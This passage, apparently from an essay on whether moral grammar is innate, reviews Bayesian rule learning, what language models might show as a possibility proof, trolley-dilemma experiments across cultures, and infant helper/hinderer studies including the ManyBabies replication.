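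Mikhail could reply that adults cannot set out to teach principles they cannot state, and few people can state the principle of double effect. Adults might still teach it by accident if they scold a child more sharply for a deliberate shove than for a careless bump. Whether this would be enough for the child to learn the principle depends on what a child can infer from a pattern of scoldings.

### Learning from suspicious coincidences

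The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives the most developed answer in *Rational rules* (2021), which explains several features of moral rules by general-purpose statistical learning. Adults tell children a rule, and the children then have to work out how far it extends. Nichols doubts that children learn the rule the way a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner of its cage.

She can do this with the size principle, which also figures in theories of how children learn words. May (2023) illustrates the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend who owns dice with between six and ten sides picks one at random and rolls it twelve times. Every roll comes up below six. Any of her dice could produce these results, but they would be a suspicious coincidence with a ten-sided die. Any particular series of twelve rolls has a probability of (1/6)^12 with the six-sided die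 and (1/10)^12 with the ten-sided die, so the results are about 459 times as probable with the six-sided die.

The same calculation works for rules. Let h be a candidate rule and |h| the number of possible violations it covers. If n examples come at random from those violations, their likelihood, which is how probable they would be if h were the rule, is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

If any example falls outside the rule, the rule's likelihood is zero. A Bayesian learner multiplies each candidate rule's likelihood by its prior, which is how probable she thought the rule was before seeing the examples, and compares the results.

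Suppose a child knows of 20 kinds of situation in which someone gets hurt at nursery. In ten, another child does the hurting, and in the other ten, another child lets it happen. The narrow rule forbids only hurting people, so it covers ten situations. The wide rule also forbids letting people get hurt, so it covers all 20. At first the child thinks the two rules are equally probable. She then sees a teacher point out some violations, and in every one a child has hurt somebody.

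| Violations seen | Likelihood under the narrow rule | Likelihood under the wide rule | Probability that the narrow rule is the right one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/20 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/400 | 80% |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/8,000 | 89% |
| 4 | 1/10,000 | 1/160,000 | 94% |

After four violations the narrow rule is 16 times as probable as the wide one, although nobody has told her that standing by is allowed. If she had started out thinking the wide rule four times as probable, the narrow rule would still end up four times as probable as the wide one. But if the teacher scolds a child even once for standing by, the narrow rule must be wrong, because it doesn't cover that case.

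The calculation assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If the teacher objects to both hitting and standing by but notices hitting more easily, the lack of scoldings for standing by is weak evidence that it is allowed, and the calculation overstates what the child can conclude.

Nichols extends the reasoning to means and side effects. In May's example, someone might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry. If adults point out only harms that someone intended, the size principle favours a rule that forbids only intended harms.

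This yields only part of the principle of double effect. A child with only that narrow rule would excuse every side effect, including the death of a patient whose doctor treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Mikhail's version also requires that the good effects outweigh the bad ones and that there be no better alternative. The size principle supplies neither condition. May adds that many ordinary wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or foreseeable side effects. A child could learn wider rules for these wrongs, but only from examples of them.

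### How people infer rules in experiments

Partington and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way about whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an imaginary island where two groups lived, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labeled each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether other islanders and a visitor were breaking the rule too.

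Participants applied the rule only to the group in the video in 54% of interpretable trials when that group made up 20% of the island's population, 45% when it made up half, and 43% when it made up 80%. People were more likely to infer a narrow rule when four violations from a single group would have been a bigger coincidence if the rule applied to everyone.

But they were much less sensitive to this than an ideal learner would be. By the formula above, the four violations are 625 times as probable under the narrow rule when the group makes up a fifth of the island, but only about 2.4 times as probable when it makes up four fifths. Partington and colleagues found that people chose inclusive rules more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference did. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds used the statistics, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply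 the rule to everyone. This is awkward for Nichols, because the poverty argument is about what children know at even younger ages. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with him that people learn morality by general means but denies that they are Bayesian learners.

People can also be too quick to infer a narrow rule. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues first applied the size principle to moral rules in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). In their experiments, after a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, participants inferred that the rule forbade causing it but not allowing it. One example moves the odds only to two to one in the table above, so participants must already have expected rules of this kind. A nativist can say that this expectation is innate.

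Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn this bias rather than being born with it. Most rules that people meet forbid doing something, so they form an "overhypothesis", a generalisation about what rules tend to be like. Participants who had just learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing one. In another experiment, examples of laws that punish accidents made people more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. These results show that experience can shift people's expectations about rules, but not where those expectations came from, since the participants had already spent years learning rules.

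Mikhail and Nichols also worked on this problem together in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023), which studied what people assume about acts that no rule mentions. In Mikhail's model, an act is permissible unless a rule forbids it. Participants read that the mice on a farm had just two rules, then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, which neither rule mentioned. Adults gave an average rating of 5.74 out of 6 when the rules forbade visiting the red and yellow barns, but 1.93 when the rules allowed visiting them. So people do not always assume that an act is permitted unless a rule forbids it, and two rules can be enough to reverse the assumption.

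Nichols also responds to Dwyer's argument, suggesting that children learn which rules hold everywhere by noticing how much people agree about them. May reports his comparison with a child in Australia who thinks of July as a winter month until she hears people in films call it a summer month. She can conclude that each view is right for its own hemisphere. Similarly, if people agree about stealing but disagree about marrying cousins, a child could come to treat the rule against stealing as universal and the rule about marrying cousins as local.

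### What the learner starts with

The child in the nursery example had only two rules to choose between, but a real child could consider many others, such as rules against hurting people on weekdays or against pushing Tom near the sandpit. If every violation so far has fitted one of these odd rules, the size principle favours it over the rule against hurting people, because it covers fewer cases. At the extreme, the principle would favour a rule that forbids exactly the acts the child has already seen adults condemn. It produces sensible results only if something else excludes such rules or gives them a very low prior.

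Nichols's learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. This bias need not be specific to morality. Children who learn the word "dog" must also ignore the possibility that it means "dog on a weekday", so a general preference for simple and natural categories might help them learn both words and moral rules.

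The learner also needs concepts to frame the rules, such as agent, cause, intention and wrong, and the model does not explain how children get them. Children need the first three anyway to predict what people will do, so "wrong" is a better candidate for an innate moral concept. But an empiricist could try, as Prinz does, to build it from the idea of a rule and the experience of other people's anger.

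If this is all the model takes for granted, the innate endowment is thin and mostly not moral. It would be considerably richer if children also had to start with the concepts of consent, privilege or unreasonable risk to learn Mikhail's rules. Nichols's examples mostly concern how widely a single rule applies, and a nativist can fairly say that learning this is a much smaller task than learning something like a law of battery with its defences. Nativists have always claimed that learning such a system without innate help is improbable, not impossible.

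### What language models add

Nobody builds the principle of double effect into a language model before training. If a trained model applied it correctly to new cases, that would show that a learner can acquire the principle from some body of data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* calls the same kind of argument about grammar a possibility proof. Such a proof undermines the claim that nobody could learn a rule from data without innate knowledge of the subject, but it does not show that children learn the rule that way.

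Children hear between two and seven million words a year. Developers train recent models, such as Meta's Llama, on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Even at seven million words a year, a child would need more than a million years to hear ten trillion.

For moral learning, the content of the training text may matter more than the amount. The poverty argument depends on the observation that adults rarely state the scope of moral rules to children, but writers often state it. A large collection of text will include statutes, court judgments, advice columns and philosophical discussions of trolley problems, many of which judge an act and give reasons for the judgment. Later training on feedback also rewards answers that people approve of. A model that judged Footbridge as most people do after this training would have had far more explicit moral teaching than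 any four-year-old.

The child is better off in other ways, because she sees faces, hears crying, and finds out what happens when she grabs a toy. Some of this may also make her task harder, because she has to work out which parts of the scene matter.

Researchers have begun to narrow the gap for grammar. In the BabyLM challenge, they train models on only 10 million or 100 million tokens, and the early results offer some support to both sides. In ablation experiments, they remove from the training text the examples a learner supposedly needs to master a construction, then check whether the model masters it anyway. A moral version could use only as much text as a child encounters, leave out every discussion of means and side effects, and skip the training on approved answers. Success under those conditions would count heavily against the third premise of Mikhail's argument. May notes that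 failure under a child's conditions could be evidence against Nichols.

Even then, matching people's verdicts would not be enough to answer the poverty argument, which concerns moral competence. A model could agree with people about every trolley case while using quite different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reason to expect such a difference with language. Text reflects speakers' beliefs and purposes as well as their grammar, so the most compact summary of the text may not contain the grammar as a separate part. Moral writing similarly mixes judgments of right and wrong with manners, law, religion and self-interest.

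Fu draws a stronger conclusion, that the performance of current language models is further evidence against a mental faculty specific to morality. If the models have learned to judge as people do, such a faculty isn't necessary for a learner with that much text. People could still have one, and it might be what allows them to learn to make moral judgments from much less.

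## What adults judge, in experiments and across cultures

The evidence that people share a moral grammar comes largely from experiments in which adults judge invented cases. Researchers vary one feature of a case at a time and see which changes alter the judgments.

### The first trolley experiments

*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reported three experiments in which 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 judged whether various acts were permissible. Most participants agreed with one another, men and women alike, and their answers fitted the act trees the researchers had drawn for the cases. Participants' explanations varied widely, and participants consistently failed to state the principles that would account for their judgments.

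That summary gives no percentages. Mikhail's slides for the University of Pennsylvania Law School compare 40 answers to Bystander and Footbridge and report a chi-squared statistic of 29.0, which measures how far the answers to the two cases differ. If 20 people judged each case, that figure implies a gap of 85 percentage points. One participant commented, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

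Mikhail later wrote a set of twelve trolley problems that also test the other conditions in his principle of double effect. In one, turning the trolley would save one person and kill five. In another, the agent has a better way to stop the trolley. Fitzpatrick notes that Mikhail found that both factors affected people's judgments, so people respond to more than whether the victim is a means. But only the cases about intention distinguish Mikhail's rules from counting lives. Someone who only counted lives would also object to killing five people to save one.

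Mikhail also used a case in which a surgeon could save five patients by removing the organs of one healthy person, who would die. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (Nye, 2014) cites Mikhail's finding that 92% of a diverse group said the transplant was wrong, while 90% said diverting the trolley was permissible.

### Five thousand visitors to a website

Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected answers from about 5,000 volunteers on the Moral Sense Test, a Harvard website. Each volunteer judged three dilemmas and a control case in which one option avoided any death without any drawback. The researchers excluded the 2.7% who failed the control. They compared only each person's verdict on the first case they saw, so that no earlier answer could influence it.

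| Agent | What the agent does to save five people | Harm to the one | Judged permissible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denise | Turns a train onto a side track where one person stands | Side effect | 89% |
| Oscar | Turns a train onto a loop where a heavy object will stop it, with a man standing in front of the object | Side effect | 72% |
| Ned | Turns a train onto a loop where a man's heavy body will stop it | Means | 56% |
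| Frank | Shoves a heavy man off a footbridge into a train's path | Means | 11% |

Frank's case differs from Denise's in several ways. Frank uses the victim as a means, but he also touches the victim and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. Ned's and Oscar's cases are designed to differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

That difference changed the result by 16 points. Denise and Oscar are 17 points apart, although both cause the harm as a side effect. Ned and Frank are 45 points apart, although both use a man's body to stop the train. So the distinction at the centre of Mikhail's model affects people's verdicts, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank. Most people also permitted what Ned did, which is impermissible under the model. A defender of the model could reply that readers may disagree about whether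 the collision on the loop is part of the rescue, in which case the 16-point difference understates how much intention matters.

The researchers divided their sample by nationality, religion, education, age and other characteristics, which gave 33 groups of at least 22 people for the comparison of Denise and Frank. In every group, significantly more people permitted Denise's act than Frank's. Visitors came from 120 countries, but 2,218 of the 2,646 people in this comparison were from the United States, while only 31 were from Brazil and 24 from India.

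Training in moral philosophy made almost no difference to verdicts on Denise and Frank, but it may have mattered for Ned and Oscar. Among people who had studied moral philosophy, 53% permitted Ned's act and 78% permitted Oscar's, a gap of 25 points, compared with 13 points among everyone else. Hauser and colleagues found no significant effect of philosophical training on this pair, but they tested for it only among people who judged both cases in one session, very few of whom judged them differently. The larger gap could mean that people partly learn to care about double effect, or that people who already care about such distinctions take philosophy courses.

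### Action, intention and contact

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, set out to separate features that Footbridge combines. They tested three principles:

- Harm by action is worse than equivalent harm by omission.
- Harm as a means is worse than equivalent harm as a foreseen side effect.
- Harm through physical contact is worse than equivalent harm without it.

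Their participants were 332 volunteers on the same website, with an average age of 37. Each rated the test cases on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The cases formed 18 pairs, six for each principle, and the two cases in each pair differed in one feature.

The stories about a runaway boxcar illustrate the design. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow the boxcar. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall. Frank pushes the man off the footbridge by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it.

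Participants rated Evan's act 0.70 points lower than Jeff's omission and 0.50 points lower than Dennis's act. They rated Frank's act 1.07 points lower than Evan's. Pushing the man therefore lowered ratings about twice as much as using him as a means did.

In 17 of the 18 pairs, the difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction. The exception was a contact pair about rubble. But most of the effects of intention were small. In five of the six intention pairs, the average difference was between 0.24 and 0.50 points on the seven-point scale, and in the sixth it was 1.12. Someone who rates one act 3 and the other 2 has given both the same verdict, so these averages do not show how many people considered one act permissible and the other not. Mikhail's rules, which have no degrees of prohibition, do not predict such small shifts.

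Cushman and colleagues also use "principle" cautiously, to mean a factor that consistently changes judgments, without assuming any mechanism behind it. Their results establish that people are sensitive to intention, but not that the mind stores a rule about it.

### Verdicts that people cannot explain

Both teams also asked participants to explain their judgments. Hauser and colleagues analysed the explanations of 597 people who had permitted Denise's act and condemned Frank's. Participants only had to name some factual difference between the stories as the basis of their judgment, but 70% of the 330 people whose answers the researchers counted failed to do so. Some said it was a gut feeling. Others explained one verdict by the number of lives at stake and the other by a ban on killing, without reconciling the two.

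Cushman and colleagues asked people to explain only those pairs of judgments that fitted one of the three principles. They coded 526 explanations, some of which fell into more than one category.

| What the explanation did | Action | Intention | Contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a difference that could account for the judgments | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit the person's own judgments | 6% | 16% | 10% |
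| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts to the story or claimed to have answered by mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Most people could explain why they judged harm caused by action worse than harm caused by omission, but fewer than a third could explain why they judged harm used as a means worse than harm caused as a side effect.

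This is the main evidence that operative principles differ from express ones. If people's judgments came from their justifications, as Kohlberg held, those who judged the cases differently should have been able to explain why.

Using paired cases also improves on Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding. Haidt asked people why incest between siblings was wrong, and many could not say. Cushman and colleagues point out that these people might hold the rule that incest is wrong, with no further principle behind it. Someone who treats Evan and Dennis differently must be responding to some difference between the cases, whether or not she can name it.

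Reading moral philosophy hardly changed people's verdicts on Denise and Frank, but it helped them explain those verdicts. Among those who had read it, 41% gave an adequate explanation, compared with 27% of the others. This is what one would expect if the reading had given them words for a distinction they were already making.

One weakness of the evidence is that Hauser and colleagues excluded 267 of the 597 explanations because they were blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. Someone who really pictured the scene that way had a good reason to condemn Frank. Cushman and colleagues tested whether such answers were honest reports of a misreading or a mistake. If they were, they should have been equally common for all three principles, but they followed 9% of the paired judgments about intention and about contact, and only 5% of those about action. At least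 some people therefore seem to have made up the explanation when they could not find a better one.

The evidence from Ned and Oscar is much thinner. Only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in one session judged them differently, so Hauser and colleagues contacted people who had seen only one case and showed them the other, an average of about 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 permitted Oscar's act and condemned Ned's. After exclusions, 23 explanations remained, and 20 were inadequate.

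The researchers contacted only people who had already condemned Ned or permitted Oscar, so anyone who judged the second case differently would automatically fit the principle of double effect. Some of the 68 may just have changed their minds in the intervening months, in which case they had no hidden principle to explain.

The gap between people's judgments and their reasons shows that the reasons they give often didn't produce the judgments. As with moral dumbfounding, the judgments could come from an emotional response rather than an unconscious rule. Mikhail and colleagues also took the gap as a sign of innateness, but children could learn a distinction from what adults scold them for, even if no adult ever states it.

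People can state some moral principles but not others, so Cushman and colleagues think that several systems produce moral judgment. They contrast this with Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism resembling the one that analyses sentences.

### Force, order and wording

If contact changes people's verdicts, a defender of double effect could call that a performance error. People's explanations give this some support, since 13% of those for contact pairs denied that the cases differed morally. But 17% of the explanations for intention pairs did the same, so a theorist who excludes contact on these grounds would have to exclude double effect as well.

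The influence of force also seems to depend on the structure of the act. Greene and colleagues reported in 2009 that personal force, force that comes directly from the agent's muscles, interacts with intention. On their account, pushing matters mainly when the agent uses the victim as a means. If force were merely a distraction, it should affect judgments whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The evidence is mixed, though, because in Cushman and colleagues' stories about burning, contact lowered ratings by 0.24 points when the harm was a means and by 0.37 when it was a side effect. An account of moral competence should include contact and force unless there is an independent reason to treat them as noise.

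People may also care whether an agent creates a threat or redirects one. Nye discusses a case from Foot in which someone must drive over a child to reach five others in time to save them from drowning. The child's death would be a side effect, since the rescue would go just as well if the road were clear. Because five lives outweigh one and there is no other way to reach them, Mikhail's version of double effect seems to permit the driver to go on. Nye finds driving over the child about as abhorrent as taking the child's organs. His reaction isn't survey evidence, but if most people share it, the two rules that explain Bystander and Footbridge are incomplete.

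The difference between people's judgments of Ned and Oscar nearly disappeared when they judged both cases in the same session. This raises a different difficulty, because Mahlmann says theorists should rely on considered judgments, and comparing two cases side by side seems a good way to consider them. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the stories looked so alike that people gave the same answer to both. That could be a performance effect, with people trying to appear consistent. It could also mean that most people, once they see what distinguishes the cases, don't think it matters.

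Cushman and colleagues' results favour the first explanation, because their participants judged many cases each and still rated harmful means slightly worse. Their seven-point scale could register a small difference that a yes-or-no question would miss. But philosophical expertise does not seem to remove the influence of order, since Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order of cases affected professional philosophers too. Fitzpatrick thinks order and framing influence the answers but do not fully explain away the main patterns.

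When rewording a story shifts people's verdicts, what the shift shows about the theory depends on what the new words change. Mikhail and colleagues made small changes to their stories so that readers would build different act trees, and verdicts shifted, which supports the theory. If verdicts also changed when a researcher described the same act as "saving five" instead of "killing one", the theory would have to attribute the change to performance, because the agent's means, end and side effects would be the same. Mahlmann complains that studies of moral competence sometimes overlook this distinction. He is right that a changed answer need not reveal a changed rule, but the same caution applies to answers that fit the theory.

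Thomson's later work shows how much reflection can change even an expert's judgment. She imagined a bystander who could turn the trolley onto another person or onto herself. Thomson thought it would be wrong for this bystander to sacrifice the other person, and that removing the option of self-sacrifice could not make it right. She concluded that turning the trolley in the ordinary Bystander case is wrong too, a view that only a small minority of participants share in most experiments. Nye sympathises with her view but does not find the argument conclusive.

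### The misconduct finding against Hauser

In 2010 Harvard found Hauser, who co-wrote several of these studies, responsible for scientific misconduct, and he resigned the following year. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded health research, found that he had fabricated or falsified data and misreported methods in studies of monkeys. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct.

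The federal findings did not cover the Moral Sense Test or the studies of human moral dilemmas discussed here, but that does not show that those studies are sound, so independent results matter more than usual. Mikhail and colleagues reported the basic pattern in 1998 without Hauser, and other researchers have since found that people are much more willing to turn the trolley than to push the man. The more detailed results about justification have less independent support.

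### The same ranking in many countries

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, the sociologist Émile Durkheim treated morality as people following their own society's rules. If trolley verdicts simply followed local rules, we might expect their ranking to differ from place to place.

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 70,000 people, in ten languages and 42 countries. In every country, participants were most willing to sacrifice one person in Bystander, less willing on the looped track, and least willing in Footbridge. This sample provides much better evidence of agreement across countries than the mainly American one from the Harvard website, but because it consists of internet volunteers, it still lacks many of the people least exposed to a shared global culture.

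Despite agreement on the ranking, the proportion of people willing to make the sacrifice in each case varied considerably between countries. People were less willing where relational mobility was low, meaning that it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* discusses one possible reason, which is that people who cannot easily replace their friends may face more pressure not to hold an unpopular opinion about sacrificing someone.

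Such pressure might only stop people from admitting what they think, in which case the differences between countries are differences in performance. But it might also make certain ideas "unthinkable", as Daily Nous puts it, and then people's moral competence itself would differ. A survey that records only answers cannot distinguish the two. The philosopher Edouard Machery, commenting on the article, took the study as more evidence for the view, which he and Stephen Stich had defended against Knobe, that philosophical intuitions differ between groups. The same data can support a claim of uniformity, based on the order of the cases, or a claim of variation, based on the percentages.

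Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested personal force and intention in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. Personal force made sacrifice less acceptable in all three groups. The interaction between force and intention was clear in the Western group, but the evidence from the other two was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded. The effect of force, which Mikhail's rules leave out, is therefore plausibly universal. It is one of the most consistent findings across cultures, and an account of a shared moral grammar should not treat it as noise.

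Agreement about trolleys also may not extend to other conflicts. Rebecca Saxe, writing in Boston Review, describes a man who can reach a wedding on time only by stealing a bus ticket from a well-off stranger. Most American adults and children say he should not take it. In the Indian city of Mysore, 85% of adults and 98% of children say he should. Both groups may well think that stealing is wrong and that people should keep their commitments to friends. If so, they share the principles but rank them differently, and a moral grammar that doesn't specify the ranking would not predict either group's verdict.

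### How much intention matters elsewhere

The word "intention" covers two contrasts. The first is between deliberate and accidental harm. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. observed that even a dog can tell a kick from a stumble, and Cushman (2015) calls the finding that people judge intentional harm more harshly one of the oldest and most reliable in moral psychology. Double effect concerns the second contrast. Neither Ned nor Oscar harms anyone by accident, since both know what will happen to the man, but only Ned needs it to happen.

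In 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared how people judge deliberate and accidental wrongs in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. People in all ten took intentions and mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but the extent varied greatly across societies and also depended on the kind of wrong. In some societies, people judged certain accidental wrongs nearly as harshly as deliberate ones.

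The finding by Barrett and colleagues bears on Mikhail's definition of battery, which requires the agent to intend harmful or offensive contact. If some societies condemn accidental harm almost as strongly as intentional harm, the definition may reflect Anglo-American law more than human nature. A defender could answer that people everywhere recognise intentional battery and that some societies add a rule against causing harm by accident. Western law sometimes holds people liable for harm they did not intend. This reply is coherent, but it means that less of the grammar is shared. The finding does not refute double effect, which the study did not test.

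Linda Abarbanell and Hauser came closer to testing double effect in a 2010 study of a rural Maya community in Mexico. Like people elsewhere, participants judged harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. They did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions, although a more educated and less rural Maya group did.

The rural community lacked the distinction between action and omission, which English-speaking volunteers in Cushman and colleagues' study could usually explain, but had the one between means and side effects, which the volunteers usually could not explain. This fits the idea that societies teach the first distinction openly while the second develops with little instruction, though the evidence comes from only one community. The result would also be difficult for Mikhail to explain, because his account of battery begins with a voluntary act.

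A common ranking of cases fits an innate grammar, but shared circumstances and shared learning could also produce it. For example, someone willing to push a person off a bridge is dangerous in any country. If people everywhere valued lives and feared personal violence in roughly the same way, they would arrive at the common ranking through an ordinary weighing of the options. The percentages could then differ because people disagreed about how bad a mistake would be.

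Researchers can test the stronger claim that everyone has the same finished rules by comparing how much weight societies give to intention. Barrett's results count against that claim for accidental harm, and Abarbanell's count against it for omissions. Both results are compatible with Dwyer's view that innate principles leave some settings open.

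## Evidence from children and patients

Adults in trolley experiments have had decades to learn whatever rules they apply, but babies have had only months, so learning is less likely to explain an ability that appears in the first year. Patients offer a different kind of evidence. If an injury takes away one of a patient's capacities and her moral verdicts then change, those verdicts probably depended on that capacity.

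### The climber, the helper and the hinderer

The best-known evidence for early moral judgment comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) tested babies aged six and ten months.

1. The baby watched a wooden shape with eyes, the Climber, try and fail to get up a steep hill.
2. Another shape, the Helper, then bumped the Climber up the hill. In alternate scenes a third shape, the Hinderer, bumped it down. The scenes repeated until the baby's attention had dropped by a set amount.
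3. An experimenter offered the baby the Helper and the Hinderer and noted which one the baby reached for.

Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the Helper. If babies reached at random, all 12 would choose the Helper in one of every 4,096 experiments. When the researchers replaced the Climber with a lifeless object, the preference disappeared, so the babies did not simply like things that push upwards.

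Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, in a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, claim only that the babies' responses share one crucial component with full moral judgments, because the babies were unaffected third parties who had never dealt with either character. Hamlin went further in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, arguing for an innate moral core that lasts for life and constrains what experience can add.

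Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*. In the original show, the Climber bounced at the top of the hill after the Helper pushed it up, and babies may like whatever they associate with bouncing. Scarf told Live Science that when his team made the Climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the Hinderer. Hamlin (2015) compared the two explanations in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* and concluded that babies' preference depended on whether the Climber gazed towards its goal. Without that cue, a baby may not realise that the Climber is trying to get anywhere, and so cannot see the push as help.

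### The ManyBabies replication

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin and still found that only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to reproduce a related finding, that 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper in a puppet show about opening a box. Hamlin and her co-workers count the attempt as a failed replication.

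ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers, then organised a much larger test. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories. The final analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. All the laboratories showed the same videos of the hill. Among babies who saw a Climber, 49.3% chose the Helper. Among those who saw a lifeless object pushed up or down, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

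If about half of the 567 babies saw the Climber, the margin of error on the first figure is about six percentage points. The original result was 93% (26 of 28 babies), and chance variation in the new sample cannot explain a gap that large.

Michael Frank, one of the co-authors, thinks two explanations remain open. In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), he writes that the original finding may have been a false positive, or that these videos may have failed to bring out a real preference, perhaps because they ran too fast. Many babies took part, but they all saw the same set of stimuli. He adds that the second explanation offers little comfort, since it means that a large group of experts tried to design a show that would produce the effect and failed. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the COVID-19 pandemic as another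 possible influence.

Hamlin helped lead the replication and co-authored that paper too, but she still holds the original claim. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and show a preference for helpers even with the failures included. They also report a new experiment in which 24 babies watched from home over a video call. A toy bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always gave it back while another always ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared on the screen, 22 of the 24 babies looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6.

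This is a strong result for a small sample, but it doesn't overturn the replication. The babies were older, saw a different story, and looked instead of reaching. McMillan and colleagues warn that a long look could express surprise, interest or confusion as easily as preference. Meta-analyses also overestimate an effect if researchers tend not to publish studies that fail to find it. The hill experiment can therefore no longer be used as evidence that babies judge others, although another version of the task may yet provide some.

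### What a preference for helpers would show

Even a reliable preference for helpers would need interpreting. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke suggests that babies may be responding to social engagement. *What babies know* explains that a helper usually copies what the struggling character is doing, while a hinderer does the opposite, so babies may like imitators. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that babies take helping as a sign of how two characters are related, rather than of what either is like in general.

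The babies' preferences also seem to be crude. In a second experiment by Woo and colleagues, one rabbit acted inconsistently on its fifth and last turn, for example by keeping the ball after returning it four times. Babies did not look significantly longer at this act than at a consistent one, and only 27 of 48 looked more at the rabbit that had helped more often. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference.

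A moral grammar classifies acts as forbidden, permitted or obligatory, whereas these experiments measure which of two characters a baby prefers. A baby could prefer the helper because helpers are good to be around, without judging the hinderer's act to be forbidden. No version of the task tests whether babies recognise anything like battery, consent or the difference between a means and a side effect.

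Early appearance also does not establish innateness. Six-month-olds have been fed and comforted since birth, so they have had ample opportunity to learn to prefer helpers. Newborns are a better test because they have had little time to learn. *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate features a study by Hamlin and colleagues in which five-day-olds preferred helping events to hindering ones. However, preferring to watch one event over another does not amount to judging it. A trait that appears late can also be innate. Adult teeth, for example, appear years after birth but are not learned.

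### Intention in young children's judgments

Experimenters can ask older children what they think. *Universal moral grammar* puts developmental psychology first among its kinds of evidence and cites a study by Sharon Nelson (1980), who told children about a boy throwing a ball to a friend. In some versions the boy wanted to play, and in others he was angry and wanted to hurt his friend. The friend either caught the ball or was hit on the head. Three-year-olds took the boy's motive into account when pictures made it clear.

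Jean Piaget had reached a different conclusion. He asked children to compare a boy who accidentally broke fifteen cups with one who broke a single cup while trying to steal jam, and many young children thought the first boy naughtier. Because the stories differed in both damage and motive, a child who noticed both could still choose the first boy and appear to ignore motive. Nelson's design varies the two separately, so it better tests whether a child can use intention at all.

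Evidence that a young child considers intention does not show that she uses it as adults do. In one study, three-year-olds tended to condemn a boy if either his motive or the result of his action was bad. In 2013 Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that between the ages of four and eight, children come to give intention more weight and outcome less. A nativist can attribute this change to performance, such as a growing ability to keep two facts in mind, while an empiricist can say that children are still learning the rule. Both accounts predict that children's judgments will shift with age.

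### Moral wrongs and broken conventions

Susan Dwyer's argument for innateness relies on the moral/conventional distinction, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel made central to research on children. In his task, an experimenter describes a child who hits someone and a child who breaks a custom, such as a rule about clothes. The experimenter asks how serious each act is and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or in another school or country. Children typically say the teacher can permit breaking the clothing rule but not hitting. Judith Smetana reported in 1981 that children as young as three answer similarly.

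The task has an advantage over Piaget's and Kohlberg's interviews because it does not require children to state a principle. But it tests several ideas at once. On Turiel's account, wrongs that involve harm, injustice or rights should be serious, wrong regardless of what an authority says, and wrong everywhere, while breaches of custom should have none of these features.

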